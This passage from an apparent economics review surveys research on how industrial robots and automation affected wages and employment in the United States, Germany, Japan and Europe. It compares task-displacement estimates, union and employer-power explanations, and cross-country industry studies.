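Another criticism concerns the many industries in the data that have almost no robots. Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2021), in *Robots at Work?*, re-examined a study by Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, who had compared industries across countries and found that robots raised productivity and wages. Between 1993 and 2007, manufacturing industries added an average of 1.97 robots per million hours worked, while industries such as farming, construction and education added 0.08. Graetz and Michaels ranked all these industries together by their increase in robots per hour worked. In that ranking, the 5th and 95th percentiles are equally far from the median, although the first gap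 is 0.09 robots per million hours and the second is 7.8. Much of their evidence therefore came from comparing manufacturing with industries that had added almost no robots.

When Bekhtiar and colleagues looked only at manufacturing, the wage gain disappeared. After they also accounted for the age and sex of the workforce, their preferred estimate turned slightly negative, although the evidence for a loss was weak. They note that this fits the American findings better than the original result did.

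Acemoglu and Restrepo did not rank industries, so that specific error does not affect their estimate. But they also compare places with many factories to places with few. Their estimate shrank but did not reverse when they controlled for manufacturing, which suggests that part of the raw gap came from that contrast.

### When high wages bring in robots

Wages also affect robot adoption, because a robot is more attractive when the worker it replaces costs more. Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots*, using US Census data on manufacturers from 1992 to 2021 linked to records of robot imports. A 10% increase in the minimum wage raised the likelihood of adopting robots by about 8% relative to the average. For example, an average adoption rate of 0.5% would rise to about 0.54%.

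*Top AI economist who found 'significant and disproportionate impact' on entry-level jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a study of about 240,000 firms. The researchers counted a firm as an adopter from when it began importing machines from Japan, Germany or Switzerland. To separate the effect of minimum-wage laws from other differences between states, they compared firms in neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border, which have similar labour markets but different minimum wages. In this comparison, the effect was 8.4%. Lichtenberg also cites research from Turkey and China in which higher minimum wages led firms to buy robots, and a German study in which plants with many workers doing simple, routine manual tasks were most likely to do so.

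High wages can lead firms to install robots, which can bias a simple comparison of robots and wages in either direction. If a state raises its minimum wage and its factories respond by installing robots, wages and robots both increase, and the comparison makes robots look better for pay than they are. In another case, a union might push pay well above the going rate, and the firm might respond by buying robots. If foreign competition later erodes the union's advantage, wages fall after the robots arrive, and the comparison wrongly attributes the fall to the robots.

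Acemoglu and Restrepo's design should remove most of the first problem. A minimum wage in Illinois has no effect on how many robots Swedish factories buy, and their results also hold when they compare only zones within the same state, which mostly share a state minimum wage. The second problem is harder to rule out. They attribute much of Europe's lead in robotics to ageing populations, which made middle-aged production workers scarce, and high labour costs probably drove some of the European adoption too. The estimate is sound as long as the pressures that led European car makers to automate did not coincide with a separate shock that hurt American car towns. Controlling for rising exports from Germany, Japan and South Korea made little difference to the estimate.

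Brynjolfsson and his co-authors did not study what happened to the jobs or pay of workers whom robots replaced, so their finding does not show that a higher minimum wage ends up lowering anyone's pay.

### After 2007

Acemoglu and Restrepo ended their main analysis in 2007 to exclude the Great Recession, but they also estimated effects over longer periods. The table shows the effect of one more American robot per thousand workers, with the same controls throughout.

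| Period | Hourly wages | Share of population in private-sector jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2007 | −0.77% | −0.39 points |
| 2000–2007 | −1.19% | −0.59 points |
| 1990–2014 | −1.13% | −0.25 points |
| 2000–2014 | −1.60% | −0.34 points |

Job losses are smaller and wage losses larger in the periods ending in 2014 than in those ending in 2007. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that employers hired some people back because wages in the affected zones kept falling. The number of robots added also rose by half, from 120,000 by 2007 to 180,000 by 2014. Multiplying the estimated wage effect by the growth in robots implies that wages in the average zone were about 1.7% lower by 2014 than in a zone with no robots, compared with about 0.8% lower in 2007. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, the national wage loss by 2014 is 1%.

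Chung and Lee (2023), in *The Evolving Impact of Robots on Jobs*, also studied 722 commuting zones but reached a different conclusion about the more recent years. They covered 2005 to 2016 in five-year intervals. Robots reduced employment and wages in the earlier intervals, but both effects gradually faded and then turned positive. The think tank ITIF (2023), which presents the study as evidence that robots do not reduce jobs overall, cites an estimate of 13 to 16 additional jobs per robot.

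The results differ partly because the two studies measure different things. Acemoglu and Restrepo compare the beginning and end of a long period, so a loss from 2003 still counts in 2014 unless wages have caught up. Chung and Lee measure changes within each five-year interval. Robots installed in the 1990s could therefore have caused lasting wage losses even if those installed after 2010 caused none. The results are still hard to reconcile, because the gap in Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates kept widening after 2007.

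The car industry may explain some of the swing from a loss of about six jobs per robot to a gain of 13 or more. Chung and Lee find that it accounts for most of the change, and they argue that digital technology and automation there both raised productivity and created new tasks, which would be the reinstatement effect. But American car makers also cut production drastically in the recession of 2008–09 and expanded again afterwards. A comparison that starts near the bottom of that slump will show jobs and wages recovering in car towns, which also have the most robots. The swing is very large for machines that do much the same work, and the recovery could have produced a good part of it.

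Other evidence for these years is of limited help. Bekhtiar and colleagues found no significant wage effect within manufacturing in 13 countries between 2008 and 2015, but they used broad industry averages. Adrianto, Ben-Ner and Urtasun (2025), in *Robots and Work*, followed American manufacturing plants from 2010 to 2022. Employment rose by about 15% in plants that adopted robots, compared with similar plants that did not, while the plants without robots lost workers. If both kinds of plant are in the same town, total employment there could rise or fall. The researchers' summary reports no results for wages.

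The estimates that run to 2014 suggest that the wage gap that opened before 2007 persisted, but the effect of robots installed since then remains uncertain. Selective publication may also affect which American results become well known. Both studies depend heavily on what happened in car towns, and a second industry with as many robots would provide a better test. Electronics has since overtaken cars in new robot installations worldwide, but Chung and Lee's data end in 2016.

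## Wages of US worker groups specialised in routine tasks

*Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2022) compares groups of workers, whereas *Robots and Jobs* compares areas and so does not show what happened to the pay of routine-task specialists in particular. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that the wages of Americans who specialized in routine tasks in rapidly automating industries fell far behind those of other workers between 1980 and 2016. These relative declines account for 50% to 70% of the changes in pay differences between groups of US workers. This is the closest existing test of the claim that automation cut the pay of routine-task specialists, but it covers more kinds of automation than robots.

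### How many tasks each group lost

Acemoglu and Restrepo divided workers into 500 groups by sex, age, education, race and whether they were born in the United States. For each group they needed a figure for task displacement, the share of the group's tasks that machines or software took over directly. Nobody records this, so they inferred it with the formula

displacement of group g = Σ a(g,i) × [r(g,i) ÷ r(i)] × f(i)

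where Σ adds up over 49 industries. The first term, a(g,i), is the share of the group's pay that it earns in industry i. Next, r(g,i) is the share of that industry pay that the group earns in routine jobs, and r(i) is the same share for everyone in the industry. Their ratio is the group's relative specialization in routine jobs. Finally, f(i) is the percentage fall in labour's share of the industry's income because of automation.

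The formula follows if firms automate only routine tasks and, within an industry, automate them at the same rate whoever does them. Suppose that routine jobs account for 40% of pay in car making, and that automation cuts labour's share of the industry's income by 30%, say from 60% to 42%. Firms must then have automated three-quarters of the routine tasks (30 ÷ 40). A group that earned 60% of its car-industry pay in routine jobs therefore lost three-quarters of that 60%, or 45% of its tasks in the industry, matching the formula (60 ÷ 40 × 30%).

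The table works out the index for an invented group of men without a high school diploma.

| Industry | Share of group's pay | Routine share of pay, group | Routine share of pay, whole industry | Fall in labour's share | Tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 50% | 60% | 40% | 30% | 22.5% |
| Retail | 30% | 30% | 30% | 10% | 3.0% |
| Construction | 20% | 10% | 20% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Total | 100% | | | | 26.0% |

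A hypothetical group of graduates might earn all its pay in hospitals, with 10% of that pay coming from routine jobs, compared with 25% for all hospital staff. If labour's share in hospitals fell by 5%, the group would have lost 2% of its tasks (10/25 of 5%).

Labour's share can also fall because firms raise their profit margins, so Acemoglu and Restrepo calculated two versions of the index. The observed version uses the whole fall in each industry's labour share between 1987 and 2016. The technology version uses only the part of the fall predicted by the industry's adoption of robots, other dedicated machinery and specialized software. Together, these technologies explain 45% of the variation in labour-share changes between industries, according to the *Supplement to "Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality"* (2022).

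### The gap in pay

The next table, which uses the observed version, sorts workers into fifths by the share of tasks their group lost.

| Fifth of workers | Tasks lost | Change in real hourly pay, 1980–2016 | Change in share of people with a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least displaced | 4.8% | +26.5% | 0.0 points |
| Second | 15.5% | +5.9% | −0.8 points |
| Third | 21.0% | +3.1% | −3.7 points |
| Fourth | 25.0% | −5.1% | −8.7 points |
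| Most displaced | 28.9% | −12.0% | −16.2 points |

The most displaced fifth consists of 36 groups, whose members are 99% men. About 61% stopped after finishing high school, and most of the rest did not finish it. In the least displaced fifth, 87% had a college degree. That fifth is also mostly male, so the comparison is largely between men with and without degrees.

Across all 500 groups, each additional percentage point of tasks lost was associated with about 1.6 points less wage growth on average. The most displaced fifth lost 24 points more of their tasks than the least displaced fifth, which implies a 39-point gap in wage growth. The actual gap was 38.5 points.

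A slope steeper than −1 fits the theory. In the simple task model, where every task takes a fixed share of spending, losing a tenth of its tasks lowers a group's wage by a tenth before any gain in productivity. More generally, the wage falls by 1/λ percent for each 1% of tasks lost, where λ measures how easily customers and firms can substitute one task for another. The simple model sets λ = 1. When substitution is harder, λ is below 1 and the wage falls further, because displaced workers who crowd into the group's remaining tasks push down the value of that work faster.

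Acemoglu and Restrepo found that the groups that lost tasks after 1980 had not already been falling behind in wages between 1950 and 1980. After 1980, groups that lost more tasks had lower wage growth in both halves of the period. With each group's sex, education and mix of industries held constant, the slope of wage growth on task losses was −1.36 (standard error 0.25) for 1980–2000 and −1.22 (standard error 0.17) for 2000–2016.

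The index also accounts for much of the growing pay advantage of college graduates. From 1980 to 2016 their pay grew about 45% more than that of otherwise similar high school graduates, in estimates that allow for changes in the number of workers in each group. When Acemoglu and Restrepo added task displacement, this advantage disappeared with the observed version of the index and shrank to about 4% with the technology version. In these estimates, most of the advantage comes from falling demand for the tasks that less educated workers did, rather than from new technology that made educated workers more productive, as many economists had thought.

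As in the area comparison, the pay figures cover only people who still had jobs, so they understate the loss if the lowest earners in each group were the most likely to stop working. The index also describes groups, so it cannot show whether individual machine operators took pay cuts or younger men from the same group started in worse jobs.

### Routine work alone, or a shrinking labour share alone

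The index multiplies routine work by the fall in labour's share of income, so either one alone might explain the whole result. Routine workers' wages might have fallen behind in every industry, perhaps because office computers spread through all of them. Or the wages of all workers in industries with a falling labour share might have fallen behind, because employers kept more of the income.

To separate these possibilities, Acemoglu and Restrepo added two measures to the regression: a group's specialization in routine jobs, whatever happened to labour's share in its industries, and its exposure to industries with a falling labour share, whatever jobs its members did there. With a further control for concentration in low-paid jobs, the coefficient on task displacement is −1.89 (standard error 0.47). The coefficients on routine specialization alone, 0.08 (0.08), and on exposure to a falling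 labour share, −0.95 (0.62), are not statistically distinguishable from zero. There is therefore no clear evidence that bookkeepers fell behind in industries that kept their bookkeepers, or that salespeople fell behind in industries that automated their factories.

The second half of that finding is weaker than the first. In the technology version of the same regression, task displacement still lowers pay (−1.69, standard error 0.58), but so does exposure to a falling labour share (−1.96, standard error 0.74). Workers in industries that adopted these technologies apparently fared worse even when their own jobs were not routine. Automation may have affected more than the jobs classified as routine, or those industries may have had other problems.

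The test also depends on how readily firms replace workers with capital when wages rise relative to the cost of machines. In their main estimates, Acemoglu and Restrepo assume an elasticity of substitution of 1, which means that such price changes leave labour's share unchanged. If the elasticity is 1.2, ordinary price changes explain part of the fall in labour's share, and automation explains less. The slope is then still −1.26 and precisely estimated without the two extra measures, but it shrinks to −0.73 when both are included, with a standard error of 0.54, so it could be due to chance. The finding that displaced groups fell behind is therefore solid, but the finding that only the combination of routine work and automating industries matters rests partly on the assumed elasticity.

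### From relative pay to real pay

The regression can only show that some groups fell behind others. Like the comparison of areas, it misses benefits that everyone shares, such as cheaper goods, because the constant term absorbs them. A slope of −1.6 could therefore arise whether automation made every group better off or every group worse off.

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated automation's effect on real wages with a model of many industries, in which displaced workers compete for other groups' tasks (the ripple effects). They assumed that automation cuts the cost of a task by 30% and that capital is available at a constant price. In the model, automation lowered the real wages of men without a high school diploma by 8.8% over the whole period. It raised total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by 3.4%, or less than 0.1% a year.

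The supplement starts from an estimated real-wage loss of 8.4% for men without a diploma and varies the assumptions one at a time. The loss shrinks to 4.8% if automation saves 50% of the cost of a task instead of 30%, and grows to 11.1% if firms substitute capital for labour more readily. Every variation gives a loss between these two figures, but its size depends on numbers that nobody has measured well.

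Average real wages rise by 5.2% in the same calculation. That agrees with Caselli and Manning's argument that workers as a whole receive the full gain from a new technology when capital is plentiful. Workers earn about two-thirds of income, so a gain of 3.4% of output raises their wages by about 5.2% if they receive all of it. But the gain is too small to compensate the men who lost the most tasks.

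Acemoglu gave the journalist Peter Dizikes (2022) the example of supermarket self-checkout machines. He said that installing them is "not going to change productivity all that much" but has fairly large effects on how earnings are distributed, especially among low-skill service workers. Customers do the scanning and bagging, probably less well than the clerks did, and the shop saves their wages.

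The model also lowers the share of changes in relative wages that automation explains. Direct displacement and shifts of demand between industries would together account for 93% of these changes. Once competition from displaced workers lowers pay in other groups too, the share falls to 47%, slightly below the 50% to 70% from the regressions.

### How much of this is due to robots

Self-checkout machines are not industrial robots, and neither are most of the technologies behind these results. The observed version of the index uses no data on technology at all. It treats any fall in an industry's labour share as automation, whether a robot arm, a payroll program or an automatic loom caused it. The technology version includes robots as one of its three components, alongside dedicated machinery and software, and its routine jobs include clerical ones that no robot could do. (Estimates that separate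 robots from software exist, and they belong with the comparison between robots and AI.)

The 50% to 70% figure is therefore for automation in general. Attributing it, or the 8.8% loss, to industrial robots overstates their effect. The area comparisons are more direct US evidence on robots alone, and they show a much smaller effect on average pay.

### Employer power as the rival explanation

The Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a Washington think tank that argues for stronger unions and a higher minimum wage, attributes weak American pay to policy rather than technology. Bivens and Zipperer (2024), in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, blame decisions that gave employers more bargaining power than workers: failing to protect the right to organize, leaving the federal minimum wage unchanged for long periods, and tolerating high unemployment.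 They don't deny that employers use new technology to take a larger share of income, but they argue that employers can do so only because workers have too little bargaining power, and that the same technology would raise pay in a balanced labour market.

EPI's *Wage suppression* quantifies this account. Between 1979 and 2017, the median worker's hourly compensation rose from $20.48 to $23.15 in 2017 dollars. If it had kept up with productivity, it would have reached $33.10. EPI divides the $9.95 gap as follows.

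| Cause | Contribution to the gap, per hour |
|---|---|
| Excessive unemployment | $2.31 |
| Eroded collective bargaining | $1.84 |
| Corporate globalization | $1.29 |
| Non-compete agreements, misclassified employees, lost overtime pay, dominant buyers | $2.13 |
| Unexplained | $2.38 |
| Automation and skill deficits | none |

EPI's *The failure of automation and skill gaps to explain wage suppression* gives four arguments for attributing no wage suppression to automation. Pay at the very top, for executives and in finance, has risen far faster than automation or skill gaps can explain. About 60% of the rise in wage inequality occurred among people with the same level of education. The pay advantage of college graduates over high school graduates grew by about 1.0 log point (roughly 1%) a year from 1979 to 2000 but by only 0.13 a year from 2000 to 2019, while the gap between high earners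 and the middle widened faster than before. Automation was also under way in the 1950s and 1960s, when inequality did not rise. Mishel (2022), in *How automation and skill gaps fail to explain wage suppression*, concludes that there is no basis for treating automation as a significant factor since the mid-1990s.

Most of these points are aimed at an older theory, in which technology raises demand for graduates and the test is whether the college premium keeps rising. Task displacement can widen wage gaps without a rising premium. A 55-year-old man with a high school diploma who loses factory work can fall behind a woman of the same age and education who works in a clinic, while the average gap between graduates and others may barely change. The slope for 2000–2016, after the college premium had stalled, was almost as steep as before. Acemoglu and Restrepo respond that new tasks kept pace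 with automation in the 1950s and 1960s, which is consistent with the absence of the pattern before 1980 but hard to prove.

EPI's criticism of what the index leaves out is stronger. The index compares averages between groups, so it cannot explain why pay became more unequal within them, or why chief executives' pay rose faster than that of other graduates. The two sides also measure different things. EPI asks why the median worker's pay grew more slowly than productivity, but if a national policy held down everyone's pay equally, the constant term in Acemoglu and Restrepo's regression would absorb the effect. Some of the largest factors EPI lists, such as high unemployment, had at least partly this kind of effect.

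The effects of other policies should show up in the regression. If union decline caused the losses, for example, the industries where unions shrank most should account for them. Acemoglu and Restrepo controlled for each group's exposure to de-unionization, rising markups (the margin of price over cost), the growing concentration of sales in large firms, and import competition, and the relationship between task displacement and pay remained. They also allowed for such changes affecting routine workers more than their colleagues, which matters for unions because assemblers are more likely than accountants to belong to one.

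If employers in industries with a falling labour share had simply used more power over their workers, low-paid workers there should have lost out whether or not their jobs were routine. Acemoglu and Restrepo tested for this in eight variants of their analysis and found no significant loss linked to low-paid jobs in any of them. In the two variants with the fullest controls, low-paid workers in these industries did better than expected.

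In regressions explaining why labour's share fell more in some of the 49 industries than in others, none of these rival causes had a detectable effect of its own. But once union decline is included, the estimate for robots is no longer distinguishable from zero, though those for dedicated machinery and software still are. Robot adoption and union decline occurred in many of the same industries, and 49 observations are too few to separate their effects cleanly.

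EPI's figure of zero is hard to reconcile with this evidence. If it were right, it would be a coincidence that pay fell for routine workers in automating industries but not for the low-paid workers alongside them. However, the evidence doesn't refute EPI's account of the median worker, since weak bargaining could have held down pay across the board while automation determined which groups' pay fell furthest.

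### Jobs that paid a premium

Bivens and Zipperer also object that economists who blame technology nearly always assume a competitive labour market, in which employers have no power over pay. The 2022 study makes this assumption, but *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) drops it. In the 2025 model, some jobs pay more than the same worker could earn elsewhere, because of union contracts, licensing rules, bargaining, or employers who pay extra to keep staff motivated. Economists call this excess a rent. It doesn't include extra pay for dangerous work or scarce skills.

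Firms have a reason to automate jobs with high wage premiums first. For example, an assembler might earn $27 an hour in a unionized plant but only $20 elsewhere, a premium of 35%. A machine that does the same work for $25 an hour saves the firm $2 an hour, so the firm replaces the assembler, which it would not do if the wage were $20. The assembler moves to a $20 job and loses $7 an hour. The economy loses $5 an hour, because it spends $25 on machinery to free up labor worth only $20 elsewhere.

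If this happens on a large scale, exposed groups should lose mainly their better-paid jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo tested this with US data from 1980 to 2016. Within exposed groups, wages fell most between the 70th and 95th percentiles, and less near the bottom, where there was little premium to lose. They also used three more direct measures to identify high-premium jobs: how much an industry or occupation pays compared with what similar workers earn elsewhere, how far pay falls when people lose such a job, and how rarely people quit. By these measures, the whole workforce moved towards lower-premium jobs, and exposed groups moved further.

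The jobs that these groups lost to automation had paid, on average, about 35% more than the workers' alternatives. The loss of this premium explains about a fifth of the relative wage decline in exposed groups. Automation accounts for 52% of the rise in inequality between groups since 1980, with 42 percentage points coming from lower demand for the displaced workers and 10 from lost premiums. The total is close to the earlier estimates, so including the premiums doesn't weaken the case that automation widened pay gaps.

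The productivity result changes much more. Cost savings from automation would have raised total factor productivity by about 3% between 1980 and 2016, but Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that the loss of high-premium jobs offset 60% to 90% of that gain. The net gain over those 36 years was only 0.3% to 1.3%, leaving very little to compensate workers who lost out.

The two explanations overlap, because the premiums that automation removes come partly from the bargaining power that EPI wants to restore. When a machine replaces a union job, an accounting exercise like EPI's may attribute the loss to eroded collective bargaining, while one like Acemoglu and Restrepo's may attribute the same loss to automation.

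A weakness of the 2025 model is that it treats premiums as fixed. A union that expects robots might accept $24 an hour to keep the work, in which case pay falls even though the firm installs no robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that the inefficient automation would not occur if workers and firms bargained efficiently over both pay and jobs. The model also does not address what happens when policy weakens unions, so that premiums shrink and firms have less reason to automate.

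## Evidence from regions and industries outside the United States

Germany had many more robots per worker than the United States throughout the 1990s and 2000s, yet robots barely affected average wages in the German regions that adopted the most. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) showed this in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* by using German data to repeat Acemoglu and Restrepo's comparison of areas. They also followed individual workers over 20 years and found clear losses for machine operators.

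### German regions

Dauth and colleagues used social security records covering private-sector employees in 402 German counties from 1994 to 2014. They measured each county's exposure to robots as in the American study, using adoption in seven other European countries to isolate adoption driven by better robots. The average county gained 4.6 robots per thousand workers, roughly three times the American increase up to 2014. The most exposed counties were Wolfsburg, Ingolstadt and Dingolfing-Landau, where Volkswagen, Audi and BMW build cars.

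The table shows the effect of one more robot per thousand workers. The standard errors, in brackets, account for correlation between places with similar industries.

| Outcome | All sectors | Manufacturing | Other sectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | +0.07% (0.18) | −0.47% (0.29) | +0.72% (0.46) |
| Average wage | −0.04% (0.03) | −0.11% (0.08) | +0.09% (0.06) |
| Jobs per robot | +0.3 | −1.7 | +2.0 |

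The wage loss of 0.04% is about a twentieth of the American 0.77%, and its plausible range, from a 0.10% loss to a 0.02% gain, excludes the American figure. Multiplied by the 4.6 robots that the average county added, the loss is still less than 0.2% over 20 years.

The split between manufacturing and the rest of the economy is less certain. With the standard errors in the table, chance could explain both the factory job losses and the gains elsewhere, although with conventional standard errors it probably could not. Manufacturing employment had been growing faster in the counties that later adopted the most robots than elsewhere, so the factory losses do not simply continue an earlier decline. Dauth and colleagues estimate that German manufacturing displacement was about half the American size, and Acemoglu et al. (2025) also describe the German job losses as smaller.

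The United States and Germany differ more outside manufacturing than within it. In American commuting zones, construction, retail and personal services lost jobs too, because local customers had less to spend. In Germany, business services such as IT, cleaning and security grew and accounted for most of the job gains outside manufacturing, while employment in hotels, restaurants and hairdressing barely changed. Dauth and colleagues point out that robots did not cause mass layoffs in Germany, which limited the damage to local spending.

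Outsourcing could account for some of this pattern. If a car maker transfers its cleaners to a contractor, their jobs move from manufacturing to services in the statistics, even though the same people do the same work. That would exaggerate both the loss in manufacturing and the offsetting gain in services, but total employment would still be correct.

Robots in the car industry produced the gains in services, whereas the job losses in manufacturing were similar whichever industry installed the robots. American car towns used much the same machines but suffered large wage losses, so the technology alone cannot explain the difference between the two countries.

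### Young workers and incumbents

German factories adjusted mostly by hiring fewer people. Manufacturing employment fell by 0.47% for each robot per thousand workers. Young people who entered the labour market after 1994 and did not start in a local factory accounted for 0.25 percentage points of that fall. Another 0.25 points came from existing manufacturing workers who were less likely to find jobs at other factories. Workers were more likely to stay at their original plants, which offset 0.17 points.

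Young people in German counties exposed to robots took service jobs instead of factory jobs. More of them earned university degrees and fewer completed apprenticeships, the usual route into German factory work. Manufacturing wages grew faster than wages in other sectors over the period, so some of them may have earned less than they would have in a factory. Dauth and colleagues think the overall effect on young workers could still be positive in the long run because of the extra education.

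To study incumbent workers, they followed 720,562 people who were between 22 and 44 in 1994 and had held the same manufacturing job for at least two years. They added up each person's earnings from 1995 to 2014, including earnings after a change of employer, occupation or sector. This avoids a weakness of regional averages, which omit people who have lost their jobs. The next table gives the effect of one more robot per thousand workers in the person's original industry, holding constant characteristics such as age, education and initial pay. Earnings are shown as a percentage of annual pay in 1994.

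| Where the person worked | Days worked over 20 years | Earnings over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Original plant | +8.4 | +2.1% (0.7) |
| Other manufacturing plants | −4.4 | −1.8% (1.0) |
| Outside manufacturing | −2.5 | −0.7% (0.5) |
| Total | +1.5 | −0.4% (1.1) |

Robot adoption hardly changed workers' total earnings. Over 20 years, a worker from an industry at the 75th percentile of robot adoption earned about €3,400 less in total than a worker from an industry at the 25th percentile, where adoption was lower by about 20 robots per thousand workers. That gap equals 8.7% of one year's pay and could be due to chance.

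Dauth and colleagues interpret the rest of the table as showing that workers who stayed at their plant gained and those who had to leave lost. The figures only partly support this. At 1994 pay, 8.4 extra days of employment are worth about 2.3% of a year's earnings, slightly more than the 2.1% gain, so longer employment at the plant can account for the whole gain without any rise in daily pay. Workers who stayed did tend to move into occupations that typically paid more, and most of the extra earnings at the original plant came from work in a new occupation. But plants choose whom to keep, and those workers might have done better than their colleagues anyway.

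The job stability does seem to be linked to robots. Dauth and colleagues ran the same analysis on people who worked in manufacturing in 1978 and followed them to 1994, before most of the robots arrived. In that period, workers in the industries that would later automate were no more likely than others to stay with their employer.

The differences between occupations are larger. A machine operator in the more exposed of the two industries lost about 41% of one year's pay over the 20 years, or roughly 2% a year. Workers in processing and maintenance lost about half as much, and clerical and sales workers lost little. Managers, legal specialists, and technical scientists such as engineers and chemists gained slightly, but these gains could be due to chance. Dauth and colleagues nevertheless describe managers and technical scientists as beneficiaries.

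Education predicted losses less well than occupation. Workers with vocational training, who make up three-quarters of the sample, lost about as much as those without it, while graduates gained, but these estimates were imprecise. This fits the task model, in which a worker's losses depend on whether a robot can do the job rather than on schooling.

*German Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of this research, concluded that incumbent workers kept their jobs but at lower wages, and that robots raised productivity but not wages, reducing labour's share of income. The 2021 version found that the average incumbent's earnings hardly changed. Both versions found losses for machine operators, which makes that result more dependable than the one for the average incumbent.

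*Automation Threat and Labor Market Power* (Byambasuren, 2025) estimates wage effects for routine workers directly. It uses German surveys of what people do at work to classify manufacturing workers as routine, non-routine manual or non-routine cognitive, then relates yearly wage changes in each district from 1998 to 2018 to the district's exposure to car-industry robots. One more robot per thousand workers raised routine workers' wages by an estimated 0.01%, with a standard error of 0.11, and the effect was not significant for any of the three groups. The estimate covers only people with jobs and measures responses within a year, so it could miss losses that build up slowly, such as those of the machine operators whom Dauth and colleagues followed for two decades.

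### Industries compared across countries

Graetz and Michaels (2018), in *Robots at Work*, compared industries rather than areas, in 17 mostly European countries from 1993 to 2007. They estimate that robots added about 0.37 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth and lowered prices. Robots did not significantly reduce total employment, but they did reduce low-skilled workers' share of it. In a 2015 version, they also reported that robots raised wages, and found some evidence that low-skilled and middle-skilled people worked fewer hours.

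*How much do robots affect jobs and productivity?* (World Economic Forum, 2015) reports that robots reduced low-skilled workers' share of pay the most and had no significant effect on high-skilled workers' employment. It contrasts this with computers, which seem to have helped high-skilled workers at the expense of the middle-skilled. Unlike the German study of 2017, it found no significant change in labour's share of income.

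Bekhtiar and colleagues reran this analysis and found that moving from the bottom to the top of the ranking of industries by robot adoption raised hourly pay by about 4%. The gain was about 9% when they predicted adoption from the share of each industry's US work hours in 1980 that were in occupations robots could later replace. The same move up the ranking left prices about 40% lower. Customers therefore received far more of the benefit than the industry's own workers, as economists would expect if workers can move between industries. A car maker that becomes more productive doesn't have to pay much more than other employers to attract staff.

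This wage gain depends on comparing factories with industries that have hardly any robots. When Bekhtiar and colleagues allowed for lasting differences between industries, in effect comparing car makers in one country with car makers in another, the gain shrank to about 2% and could be due to chance. Among manufacturers only, these three methods gave estimates between −0.1% and −1.0%. Adding the age and sex of the workforce to the method that predicts adoption changed its estimate to −2.2%, with a standard error of 1.3.

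The result for low-skilled workers also changed. Across all industries, their share of hours fell by about 6 percentage points from the bottom of the ranking to the top. Within manufacturing, once Bekhtiar and colleagues controlled for age and sex, the low-skilled share hardly changed, and the middle-skilled share fell by one to two points. Many German machine operators are middle-skilled, so the revised pattern is closer to the displacement of routine workers found in the regional studies. However, the middle-skilled loss is not significant when Bekhtiar and colleagues predict adoption from replaceable occupations, and schooling is only a rough measure of who does routine work.

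Graetz and Michaels also used a second predictor of robot adoption, the amount of reaching and handling in an industry's work. They expected industries with more of it to adopt more robots. This held across all industries, but within manufacturing, those industries adopted fewer. Bekhtiar and colleagues conclude that economists should not rely on this predictor, which had produced the largest estimated wage gain, about 12%.

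### Japan

Japan is the clearest case of robots going together with higher employment. *Robots and Employment* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2022) uses the Japanese robot association's records from 1978 to 2017 to calculate robot prices from the number and value of robots sold for each application, such as welding or assembly. Welding robots became much cheaper and assembly robots less so, which helped vehicle makers, who weld, more than electronics makers, who assemble. If cheaper robots reduced employment, it should have grown more slowly in the industries whose robots fell most in price.

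Adachi and colleagues found that in Japan, a 1% fall in the price of robots raised an industry's use of them by 1.54% and its employment by 0.44%. They attribute the employment gain to lower costs, which allowed manufacturers to cut prices and sell more. The result held when they excluded the car and electrical machinery industries, whose heavy buying might have affected robot prices.

They also compared Japanese commuting zones and found that one more robot per thousand workers raised employment by 2.2%. They put the comparable American figure at a loss of 1.6%. Nearly all the Japanese gain was in manufacturing, the sector that lost jobs in Germany. These estimates are for employment, not pay. In their model, workers move freely between industries and so all earn the same wage. Stronger demand for labour would therefore tend to raise pay in every industry, including those without robots.

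The table sets the results side by side. Only two rows identify workers by the kind of work they do.

| Study | Place and period | Comparison | Result | Routine workers identified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dauth and colleagues | Germany, 1994–2014 | 402 counties | Wages −0.04% per robot per thousand workers | Only for jobs, not wages |
| Dauth and colleagues | Germany, 1994–2014 | Individual manufacturing workers | Average earnings almost unchanged; machine operators lost 41% of a year's pay over 20 years | By occupation |
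| Byambasuren | Germany, 1998–2018 | Districts, year by year | Routine workers' wages +0.01% per robot per thousand workers, not significant | Yes |
| Graetz and Michaels, as rerun by Bekhtiar and colleagues | Mostly Europe, 1993–2007 | Industries ranked by robot adoption | Wages +4% to +9% from bottom to top | By education only |
| Bekhtiar and colleagues | Same, manufacturing only | Industries ranked by robot adoption | Wages −0.1% to −2.2% from bottom to top | By education only |
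| Adachi and colleagues | Japan, 1978–2017 | Industries and commuting zones | Employment +2.2% per robot per thousand workers | Not in the main estimates |

### Unions and employers' power over pay

The usual explanation for the gap between Germany and the United States is that German workers have more protection. Works councils, which employees elect to represent them within a plant, can agree to depart from an industry-wide pay deal to prevent layoffs. A firm and its workers can therefore settle pay and jobs together, and Acemoglu and Restrepo's work on wage premiums implies that this should prevent some wasteful automation.

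Dauth and colleagues split German counties into two halves by the share of workers who belonged to a union in 1993. One more robot per thousand workers lowered manufacturing employment by 0.26% in the more unionized half and 0.75% in the less unionized half. Robots also increased the number of workers who stayed at their original plants, and this effect was twice as large in the more unionized half.

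The difference of 0.5 points has a standard error of about 0.6 if the two halves are independent, so it could easily be due to chance. Unionized counties may also differ in other ways, as Dauth and colleagues acknowledge. The test covers jobs, not wages. If unions accept lower pay in return for job security, counties with strong unions could have fewer layoffs but larger wage losses.

Byambasuren estimates that in eastern Germany, where unions are weaker than in the west, one more robot per thousand workers lowered routine workers' wages by about 0.5%, both in districts with low union coverage and in districts with high coverage. Neither estimate is statistically significant. In western Germany, both estimates were close to zero. Union coverage therefore made no detectable difference to the wage effect.

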